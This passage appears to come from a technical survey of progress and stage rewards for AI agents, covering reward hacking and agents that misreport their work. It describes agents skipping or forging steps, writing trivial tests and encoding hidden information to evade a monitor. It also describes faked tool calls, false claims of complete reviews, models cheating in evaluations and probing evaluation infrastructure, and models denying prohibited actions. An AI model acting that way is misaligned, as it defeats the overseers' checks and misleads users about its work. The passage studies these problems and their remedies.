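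Sorting recorded attempts correctly doesn't guarantee reliability either, because those attempts come from policies that have not yet learned to exploit the score. SARM2's whiteboard task includes a mild example. The first policy sometimes held the board by the lower bar of its stand, a grip that appears in none of the demonstrations. The board tilted and sprang back with every stroke but still got cleaner, so a score for progress alone would have rewarded the grip. Chen and colleagues labelled those segments as adjustments worth nothing, and the trained policy stopped using the grip. They could do this because the behaviour appeared before the one-time labelling, but later rounds had no further labelling to catch new ways of exploiting the score.

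A progress score can also be useful without becoming a reward. In *Reasoning on Call* (Cen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a robot's policy runs on its own until a monitor estimates that progress has stalled, reversed or begun to fluctuate, or predicts that a subtask is over. A language-model agent then examines the scene, and the robot moves on only after the agent has verified that the subtask is complete. On a benchmark of nine simulated tasks, this system succeeded in 99.6% of trials, 24 percentage points more than a system whose agent reviewed the policy's actions much more often, and it used about a third as many tokens. The two systems used different language models, which may explain part of the difference in success rate. A wrong progress estimate in this system can cause a needless review or a missed one, but it doesn't train the policy to produce more of the same error.

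## Stage rewards for software agents and their effect on reward hacking

Software agents work with files, databases and web pages, which a program can often read directly, whereas a robot's reward model has to infer from images whether a cup is clean. Designers of software agents therefore have more ways to check whether a stage is finished, but an agent can pass some of these checks much more easily than others without doing the work.

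### Programs, learned models and judges

The most direct method is a program that checks the state of the environment. The ALFWorld simulator tracks whether the cup is clean, so a line of code can test this. In a software repair, the program could run a test that reproduces the fault. Such a check returns the same result for the same state, whatever the agent writes about its work. But it covers only what its author thought to test, and somebody has to write one for every stage.

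A learned process reward model can score steps that nobody has written a check for, but its scores may be badly wrong for behaviour that its training runs don't contain.

A language model acting as a judge needs only instructions and a record of the step. In *RLAnything* (2026), the judge for ALFWorld reads the agent's prompt and response and returns 1 or −1, based on the quality of the step and its likely effect on the outcome. For tasks on a computer screen, the judge reads a summary of earlier actions, the two latest screenshots and the action between them. A judge can assess things that are hard to program, such as whether a bug report identifies the real cause. However, some of what it reads may be the agent's own account of its work.

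Process rewards have a reputation for being safer than outcome rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists learned outcome reward models as "easier to hack" and process reward models as "harder to hack". It also describes process reward models as a direct application of potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. Adding up step scores doesn't guarantee this, so the claim that process reward models are harder to hack needs experimental support.

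### AgentPRM: labels from the agent's own attempts

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a household agent on ALFWorld with AgentPRM, a method that needs no human labels for individual steps. The current policy attempts each training chore several times, and the method groups runs with the same history and next action. Each group's average discounted return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes the label for that action.

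Suppose eight runs reach the sink with a dirty cup by the same route, and γ is 1. Five of them clean the cup and four of those five succeed, so cleaning gets a label of 0.8. The other three walk off and one succeeds, so walking off gets about 0.33. The label estimates the chance of eventual success, so cleaning the cup scores well whether or not the designer listed it as a stage.

The reward model learns to predict these labels by minimising

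loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

where q is the label and p is the prediction. For a label of 0.8, the loss is smallest when the model predicts 0.8.

The policy then generates different responses to the same situation, the reward model ranks them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the previous one, because the reward model was trained only on the previous policy's runs. The cycle then repeats with new runs.

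Choudhury ran three rounds of 10,000 runs each, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for both the policy and the reward model. The table shows success on chores outside the training set, with at most 30 actions per chore. In the last column, the agent writes 16 candidate responses on every turn and uses the one the reward model scores highest.

| Policy | All chores | Cleaning | Two objects | All chores, best of 16 |
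|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64.9% | 74.2% | 35.3% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 80.6% | 58.8% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 87.1% | 58.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 90.3% | 64.7% | 91.0% |

These are large gains for a small model. But the comparison doesn't include an agent trained only on the final outcome, so it doesn't show how much the process rewards contributed.

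AgentPRM also gives one of the clearest examples of an agent hacking a process reward. With a reward model trained on 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate rose to 82% and then, after about 400 training steps, fell to 70%, even though the process reward on validation chores kept rising. The agent had learned to write responses that the reward model overrated. Training compares responses one turn at a time and never adds up the scores, so the cause can't have been a loop of repeated bonuses like the one in the pick-up example.

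Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data to try to detect reward hacking without measuring success. All their scores rose together, so comparing them did not reveal the problem. Training a new reward model on the latest policy's runs did help, which is one reason for working in rounds.

### What scoring progress can catch

An outcome reward model can score a failed run as a success if the ending looks right, whereas a model that tracks progress can account for missing steps. *ProgRM* (2025) tests this with agents that carry out tasks in the WikiHow app on a simulated phone.

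In the first version, the progress labels come from the steps that successful runs have in common. If every successful run takes a cup, cleans it, goes to the cabinet and puts the cup inside, those four steps form a recipe, and each adds 0.25 to the label. A run that takes a cup and then wanders stays at 0.25. The second version takes its labels from milestones that the app's test environment already checks with code. In both versions, the agent's reward on each turn is the change in predicted progress.

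The table gives results for 150 test tasks. The last column counts failed runs that the reward model classified as successes.

| Reward model used in training | Tasks completed | Failed runs classed as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88 | 33 of 62 |
| Progress, from common steps | 89 | 11 of 61 |
| Progress, from program-checked milestones | 93 | 2 of 57 |

The numbers of successes and failures match those of the three trained agents, so each reward model was apparently tested on the agent that had trained against it. That makes the last column more useful than accuracy on old recordings, because reward hacking would produce failed runs with high scores. A high score on a failed run could also be a mistake by the reward model, and the table doesn't separate the two. The better reward models didn't lead to a clear gain in success either, since five extra tasks out of 150 could easily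 be due to chance.

Searching harder for high scores can also expose a weak reward model. In *AgentPRM*, a different system with the same name, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict both the chance of success after each action and how much the action changed that chance. They used its scores to guide a search in which the agent explores several continuations and keeps the best-scoring ones. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, they widened the search from two saved paths with two continuations each to eight saved paths with eight continuations each. Success rose from 30.5% to 62.5% with their reward model but fell from 19.5% to 8.0% with an outcome reward model. Xi and colleagues mention reward hacking and false positives as possible reasons for such declines, but they didn't measure either.

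Both comparisons use a learned outcome model as the baseline. When a program checks the final result, as in ALFWorld, the outcome reward may already be hard to exploit. Adding rewards for judged stages gives the agent feedback sooner, but those rewards are easier to exploit.

### How much protection five checks provide

Suppose a task has five stages with a check after each, and every check passes bad work 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a run that is bad at every stage passes all five checks with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000. If one judge does all five checks and repeats the same mistake each time, the run passes 10% of the time, or 10,000 times as often.

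Partly shared errors do nearly as much damage as fully shared ones. If one bad run in 100 contains something that gets past all five checks, such as a confident summary that the judge always accepts, at least 1% of bad runs get through, a thousand times the rate for independent checks. The scores from Choudhury's reward models all rose together, which suggests that training on different data is not enough to make errors independent.

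The multiplication also assumes that the agent does bad work at every stage. An agent that skips only the washing does the other four stages properly, so only one check can catch it. It gets past that check 10% of the time, even if the checks' errors are independent.

More checks also reject more honest runs. If each of five checks wrongly rejects 5% of honest runs, independently of the others, about 23% of honest runs fail at least one check (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). Shared errors are less harmful here, because if all five checks reject the same honest runs, only 5% fail.

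The designer could require only four passes out of five, which would reduce the share of honest runs that fail to 2.3%. Assuming independent errors, a run that is bad at every stage would pass about once in 2,200 attempts, which may still be acceptable. But an agent could skip any one stage without losing any reward, as long as the other four checks pass its good work.

Training makes even rare errors matter, because the agent gets many attempts and repeats whatever earned a reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent for 160 steps, with 32 runs on each of 32 problems per step, or about 164,000 runs in total. If all of these runs were bad, an error with a probability of one in 100,000 per run would occur once or twice, and an error with a probability of 10% would occur about 16,000 times.

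### Lean4AgenticRL: judged stages with a guard

In Wang and colleagues' system, the agent first explores the task and writes a plan, such as reproducing a bug, finding its cause, fixing it and testing the fix. A language model translates the plan into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with conditions that must hold before and after each stage. Another call to a language model assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage. Programs check the conditions that code can decide, and a language model judges the others. Lean can verify how the conditions combine, but it can't guarantee that the translation, the division into stages or the language model's judgments are correct.

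Each step's reward then depends on the final tests, the check of its stage and a check of the step itself.

| Final result | Stage passes | Stage fails | Step breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Task failed | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

A stage that passes in a failed run still earns less than a stage that fails in a successful one, so the final result counts for more than the judge's opinion. The trainer uses stage rewards only when all the runs on a problem fail or at least 75% succeed. In those cases, the final result gives little or no information about which runs were better. In all other cases, every step gets 1 if its run succeeded and −1 if it failed.

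Keeping the stage rewards small limits the judge's influence less than it appears to. When every run fails, the rewards differ only because of the stage checks. The algorithm subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the attempts at a stage get −0.8 and half get −1.2, the mean is −1, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the stage checks counted ten times as much. On the hardest problems, the stage checks provide nearly all the training signal.

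Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can satisfy a judged condition through empty activity. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can rerun the same test several times without fixing anything, and the judge may accept this. So they added the third check, which uses programs to look for such activity. It penalises steps such as running the same command for the third time in a row, printing fixed text, or repeating a command when nothing has changed. A step that breaks no rule earns nothing extra, so the agent can't collect rewards from this check.

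In a 30-step training run without the guard, repeated commands rose to 66.8% above the untrained model's level, while they almost disappeared in the same run with the guard. The agent trained without the guard also made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with it, and solved fewer problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues (49.4% against 56.0%).

This ablation shows that judged stage rewards can cause hacking that a simple program prevents. It can't show that the guard prevents hacking in general, because the same rules define the penalties and count the violations. An agent that varied its pointless commands might still earn rewards from the judge without adding to the count. Even with the hackable version of the reward, the trained agent solved more problems than the untrained model, which solved 44.0%.

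The 9-billion-parameter agent reached 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the full method. A 27-billion-parameter agent improved from 69.6% to 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. It improved less on SWE-bench Verified, from 83.0% to 84.2%, but scores on that benchmark are approaching the maximum.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how often the checks were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 5,912 stage verdicts from 1,200 training runs and disagreed with 4.84% of them, often because the judge had seen only part of a long record. The researchers checked a sample of 60 of these reviews and found no errors. Each run had about five stages, so if the errors were independent, about 22% of runs would contain at least one wrong verdict. The 4.84% includes both good work that the judge rejected and bad work that it accepted, and only the second kind of error can teach an agent to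 hack.

### HIPIF: penalties without stage bonuses

*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses no positive stage rewards. The agent writes its own subgoals and decides when each is complete. It then replaces that subgoal's detailed history with a short record, which leaves less old text in the prompt.

Each step is scored on the final outcome, minus penalties for errors that a program can detect from the environment's responses. One penalty applies when a subgoal names an object or location that isn't in the available context. Another applies when a run succeeds but one of its subgoals ended in a failed action, which ALFWorld marks with the response "Nothing happens". The agent also loses reward for repeating an action under the same subgoal and getting the same observation, and for breaking the output format.

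Diao and colleagues penalised only clear errors, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. The agent gains nothing by declaring a subgoal complete, and if it evades every penalty, it still receives only the ordinary outcome reward.

Penalties can still discourage useful behaviour. Lean4AgenticRL's rule against repeated commands would penalise an agent for checking three times whether a slow server has started, even though that may be the right thing to do. Penalties also provide little information about which of several reasonable steps is best. If no run finishes the cup task, a bonus for cleaning the cup distinguishes the run that got furthest, while HIPIF's rules distinguish only the runs that made obvious mistakes.

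### Skipped and forged steps

Agents sometimes take shortcuts through the intermediate stages of a task even when nobody is training them on stage rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. Each type of task has six steps and always has an honest solution. The prompts tell the agent to complete the task and don't mention monitoring.

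A program classified the exploits using logs of commands and file access. The most common category, at 31%, was sequence manipulation, in which the agent skips a required step or forges its result. Another 24% used information that was available near the task but not meant to be part of it. The remaining categories were tampering with the evaluation, exploiting weaknesses in how the grader reads the output, tailoring the work to visible checks, and trying to disrupt the grading.

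The table shows the share of evaluations with an exploit for five of the models. The harder versions require more honest work but offer the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining, but the developers then relied mainly on supervised examples for V3 and on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. The gap in their hacking rates suggests that reinforcement learning increased hacking, although their training also differed in other ways. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

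Exploits also became more common when Thaman linked steps into longer chains. The rate was low for chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five, where it averaged 8.1%. The fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman suggests this makes shortcuts more attractive.

An agent can earn a stage reward with a forged file if the grader only checks that an output exists, so the grader should recompute the output. In the linked tasks, the grader recomputes earlier results and rejects forgeries that only have the right format. In a separate test, Thaman combined explicit step verification with stricter grading, restricted file access and randomised intermediate outputs. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Of the individual measures, stricter grading reduced exploits the most, by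 41.5%, followed by restricted file access at 36.9%, so step verification alone helped less than either.

The benchmark measures how often finished models take shortcuts. It doesn't compare models trained with and without stage rewards, so it can't show whether these rewards make reward hacking more or less likely.

### MONA: approval without later rewards

An agent can pass one stage's check while setting up a hack at a later stage. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to obtain the undeserved reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it by crediting the earlier step for the later reward it made possible.

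MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, scores each action for its immediate result and for how useful its consequences are likely to be. Training then chooses the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval

and passes back no reward from later steps. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

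Suppose an agent writes the checklist for its own cup task. The overseer gives 0.8 for a thorough checklist and 0.7 for an easy one, and the agent later gets a reward of 1 if it passes. It passes the thorough checklist half the time and always passes the easy one. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so the thorough checklist earns 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 on average and the easy one earns 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, and the agent learns to write easy checklists. MONA uses only the overseer's scores of 0.8 and 0.7, so the agent learns to write thorough ones.

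In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded correct tests regardless of how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor code then passed. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better code, although both methods used the same rewards for each step. The result held across ten training runs per method.

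In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively, and used that tone to decide in the second step. It scored higher than was possible without nationality and almost never triggered the monitor. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as legitimate information allowed.

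A penalty-only check at one stage did not stop the agent from using that stage to hack the next. However, the penalty doesn't seem to have taught the agent to hide nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, the agent still encoded nationality in the tone.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. If that took 20 steps, it would earn 1.8 points, compared with 0.9 for pushing in one box in 10 steps. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended.

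The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but it went back to hiding nationality in the tone because this improved the frozen model's decisions. AgentPRM's labels have a similar weakness because they come from the results of later turns. An action that sets up a successful hack would get a high score, even though training considers each turn separately.

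MONA lowers performance somewhat. An agent can't learn even an excellent strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that experts first took for a mistake. In the grid, adding noise to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at completing the task. Letting rewards pass back over several steps restored its performance, but passing them back over too many steps made the hack return.

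MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have hard-coded the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most hacks in other ways.

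## Agents that misreport their progress

A trainer, manager or user who can't inspect the state of a task may have only the agent's account of what it did. Suppose an agent puts a cup in the cabinet and reports that the cup is clean, but a checker rejects the report. The agent may be mistaken, because it washed the cup but its observations never mentioned a remaining stain. It may never have gone to the sink, in which case its action record contradicts its report. Or the cup may be clean and the checker wrong, perhaps because the checker looks for the words "the cup is clean" and the agent wrote "washed and put away".

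These cases need different remedies. A mistaken agent needs better information about the kitchen. An agent that contradicts its own record already has the information and needs an incentive to report it accurately. When the checker is wrong, training on its judgments penalises the agent for reporting accurately.

### Progress the agent can't see

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent try to increase sign-ups on a website. In each cycle, the agent edited the site, and a gate either kept the change or restored the previous version. A simulator calculated how many users would sign up, based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The simulator ran on a separate network, and Park and Choi confirmed before every run that the agent couldn't reach it.

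One experiment compared three gates for deciding whether to keep an agent's changes. The first accepted the agent's own claim that a change was an improvement. The second used a stronger model as a judge, which read the full files and the changes and was instructed to reject anything without evidence. The third was an external check that kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each gate had three runs of six cycles, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

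| Gate | Useless or harmful changes kept | Improvements kept | Sign-ups at the peak | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External check | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups fell or stayed the same. In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and the next three, which it described just as favourably, lowered them to 91. Nothing in the agent's context showed the fall, so these claims were mistakes, but the agent could still have said it wasn't sure.

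The external check's 0% and 100% are true by definition, because the check is also the measurement. The judge's errors are more informative. It accepted a new banner and list of benefits that made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected some rewrites that would have added 15 or 16. Its reasons were plausible, but nothing it read showed how these users would react.

A second task had requirements that were visible in the files, such as an email field, three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. On this task, the same judge kept no useless changes. The agent's own claims were still a poor guide, and half the changes kept on the basis of them achieved nothing. A stronger judge therefore helps when the material it reads contains the evidence.

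This small pilot used one agent model and simulated users, so more runs could change the order of the final scores. An external check can also measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted seven more sign-ups, but according to the judge, the change would only add unverified ones.

### Reviews that agents left unfinished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* presents OverclaimBench, a test in which the evidence against a false claim is already in the agent's context. The agent must review a set of files and report how it covered them. The five tasks are planning a software team's next work period, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files fit in each model's context window,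 so an agent could have read everything.

A program checks which files the agent opened. The check is lenient, because a single line unique to a file counts as opening that file. A language model then classifies the agent's final report as claiming a complete review, admitting a gap or not mentioning one. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. The last three columns give shares of the incomplete reviews.

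| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
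| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All runs | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't disclose that its review was incomplete. If both false claims and omissions count as misleading, the share of incomplete reviews that were reported misleadingly ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the same family, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

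Tara Research, which built the test, also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew about the gap.

In another 1,200 runs, Tara Research either required or prohibited delegation to sub-agents. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. A manager can produce this result without adding any false claims if it passes on its workers' reports unchecked.

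The rates don't apply to agent work in general. Tara Research designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus.

### False claims about real work

A report can be false even when the agent did a lot of work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. The others misdescribed an observation, attributed evidence to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

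In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but the user's request concerned a different repository. In another, the agent uploaded a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. Both agents had access to the evidence against their claims. Whether they ignored or misread it is less clear, and Yang and colleagues don't try to establish intent.

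The 69.3% is a share of claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so it doesn't show how common false reports are. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 other reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a challenged claim. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, although half the cases took less than six.

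### Where in a task reports fail

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues tested agents' progress reports at every stage of a task. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases, and told the agent to end each message with a label showing whether it still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had nothing left to do. A program worked out the correct label by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment.

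In the telecom cases, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave correct labels at least 90% of the time before acting and about 88% of the time after finishing. In between, they were right only 5.8% to 11.5% of the time. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of the task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels at that point understated progress by naming a stage the agent had already left, and the rest claimed completion too early. Only the early claims of completion are progress misreporting in the sense used here, but an understated report can also do damage if it leads other software to repeat a step.

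Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, had the opposite pattern. They named the right stage 74% to 100% of the time in the middle of the task, but 48% to 64% of the time after finishing. When they were wrong after finishing, they always named an earlier stage. They may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved, since most of these errors came before the customer had done so.

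A researcher can't choose when a report is due in a customer conversation, so Wang and colleagues also wrote scripted tasks with fixed histories. In these tasks, models usually failed by leaving out the label or calling a tool instead of reporting. Stating the correct stage in the prompt closed little of the gap between reports during the task and reports at the end, so not knowing the stage can't be the main cause. A reminder to report added at most 9.3 percentage points, while the gap was 29 to 89 points for most models. Turning on reasoning did not fix the problem either.

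In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the agent's progress the same but removed a tool it needed for the unfinished step and told it that another system was responsible for that step. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments, each a model with its own settings. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show the effect of removing the tool alone. Some agents may have meant that their own part was over. In the cup task, an agent that hands a dirty cup to another robot has finished its work, but the chore isn't done, and a single "completed" label doesn't distinguish between the two.

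Missing reports can do as much harm as false ones. In a separate set of runs, Wang and colleagues compared a system that used the agent's labels to decide when to stop with one that stopped when the agent made no more tool calls. The task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower for the system with labels. That system stopped because of a missing label in 22.7% of runs and because of a premature claim of completion in 1.6%. The agents in the two systems also had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

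### When the checker is wrong

GPT-6 Astra's results in the telecom cases depend on how strictly a program reads its labels. The model wrapped its replies in JSON, a data format, and the strict version of the program rejected them all for breaking the required format. The resulting score of 0% at every stage therefore doesn't measure how well the model judged its progress. When Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper and rescored the same replies, the model scored 99.6% before acting, 100% in the middle and 48.1% after finishing.

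A checker that interprets the meaning of a report makes different errors. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions and their results. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims. The same model found 60% when given only a one-line request to look for them. About 9% of FaithDetector's alarms were wrong. In one, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The command normally does this and had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. People labelled the reports used in this test, and their mistakes may overlap with the detector's.

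### Asking an agent whether it cheated

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried asking the agent directly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within stated rules. Cheating means leaving the scope of the task or breaking a rule to take a shortcut. Every model AISI tested for this tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one task that a configuration error had made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

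When AISI asked the models afterwards about prohibited or suspicious actions, they did not consistently acknowledge them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI notes may be a genuine misunderstanding rather than a lie. The models' written reasoning was not a reliable substitute for asking them, since it often didn't mention the cheating. AISI found the cheating attempts with a language-model monitor that may have missed some, so its cheating rates are minimum estimates.

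### Why a false claim can cost less than the work

An agent whose grader reads only the final report, and believes it, has an incentive to claim success falsely. The incentive grows with the difficulty of the task, because honest reports earn less on average as tasks get harder, but a false claim of success earns the same. Suppose a report of success earns 1 point and a report of failure earns 0. By always claiming success, the agent would gain an average of 0.1 points on a task it completes 90% of the time, and 0.7 points on a task it completes 30% of the time.

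The incentive is even stronger if the grader gives lower scores to reports that admit a gap. Some agents in Thaman's benchmark took the same shortcut within a single stage by forging an intermediate result.

There is some direct evidence that training can have this effect. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores a judge gave it without making the predictions more accurate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that OpenAI blamed similar grading for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. OverclaimBench tests finished models, so it can't show what caused their behaviour.

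The same paper suggests another explanation. If every training task is easy enough for the agent to do all the work it reports, then claiming completion and completing the task always earn the same reward. The agent may learn either one, and the difference appears only when a later task is long or tedious. A perfect grader wouldn't prevent this, because there would be no false claims to penalise. To fix it, training would have to include tasks that the agent often fails to finish.

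### Rewarding changes of state

The simplest remedy is to ignore what the agent says, as ALFWorld's reward does. Park and Choi tested this idea directly on a task with many steps, using an external check that runs while the agent works and requires no training. They also ran a version that told the agent only whether its change was accepted, not the number of sign-ups. This version ended with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, close to the full version's 113.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding bad changes, though three runs are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from showing the agent the numbers.

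A check on an agent's progress should read the environment rather than the record of the agent's actions, because the agent may be able to alter that record. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some expected the grader to inspect the record. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to the OverclaimBench paper.

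Rewarding an agent for the state of the kitchen removes the benefit of lying to the grader, but it gives the agent no reason to report accurately to the user. It can still say that it washed a cup it never touched. Yang and colleagues therefore propose scoring the report separately. A trainer would compare overstated, accurate and overcautious reports of the same work. All three would get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one would get full credit for reporting. The overcautious report is included because an agent could otherwise avoid false claims by saying very little.

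Yang and colleagues have tested FaithDetector on reports of real multi-step work but haven't used it as a reward. They warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

### Credit for admitting failure

A grader can also give partial credit to an agent that accurately reports being blocked. Suppose an agent has failed to clean the cup. An honest report earns h. A false claim earns 1 if nobody checks it and loses k if somebody does. If the grader checks a share c of all reports, the false claim is worth

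(1 − c) − ck

on average, so honesty pays better when c is greater than (1 − h)/(1 + k). If admitting failure earns nothing and a caught lie has no penalty, the grader would have to check every report just to make the two equally good. With 0.3 points for an honest admission, it has to check more than 70% of them. Adding a penalty of 1 for a caught lie brings this down to 35%.

The credit creates an incentive to give up. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of finishing if it uses all 50 turns. With γ = 1, trying and then reporting honestly earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, which is better than the 0.3 for stopping at once. With γ = 0.99, the same 0.44 comes 49 turns later and is worth only about 0.27, so the agent earns more by declaring itself blocked on the first turn. The grader therefore also has to verify the obstacle. A report that there is no cup in the kitchen should earn credit only if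 it is true.

After the problems with o3, OpenAI used a version of this remedy, training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, which came out later, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Including reports that didn't mention the gap, 93.6% of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports. This is not a controlled test of the remedy, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. Also, an agent that has learned to admit that a task is impossible hasn't necessarily learned to admit that it stopped reading halfway through one it could have finished.

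### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward models for honesty. After the model answers, it is prompted to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

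An agent might earn 1 point by convincing a grader that a dirty cup is clean. If it then confesses that it skipped the washing, it keeps that point and also earns a reward for confessing honestly, so it has no reason to hide the shortcut or to stop taking it. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. If a trainer later used a confession to take back the point, the agent would again have a reason to lie.

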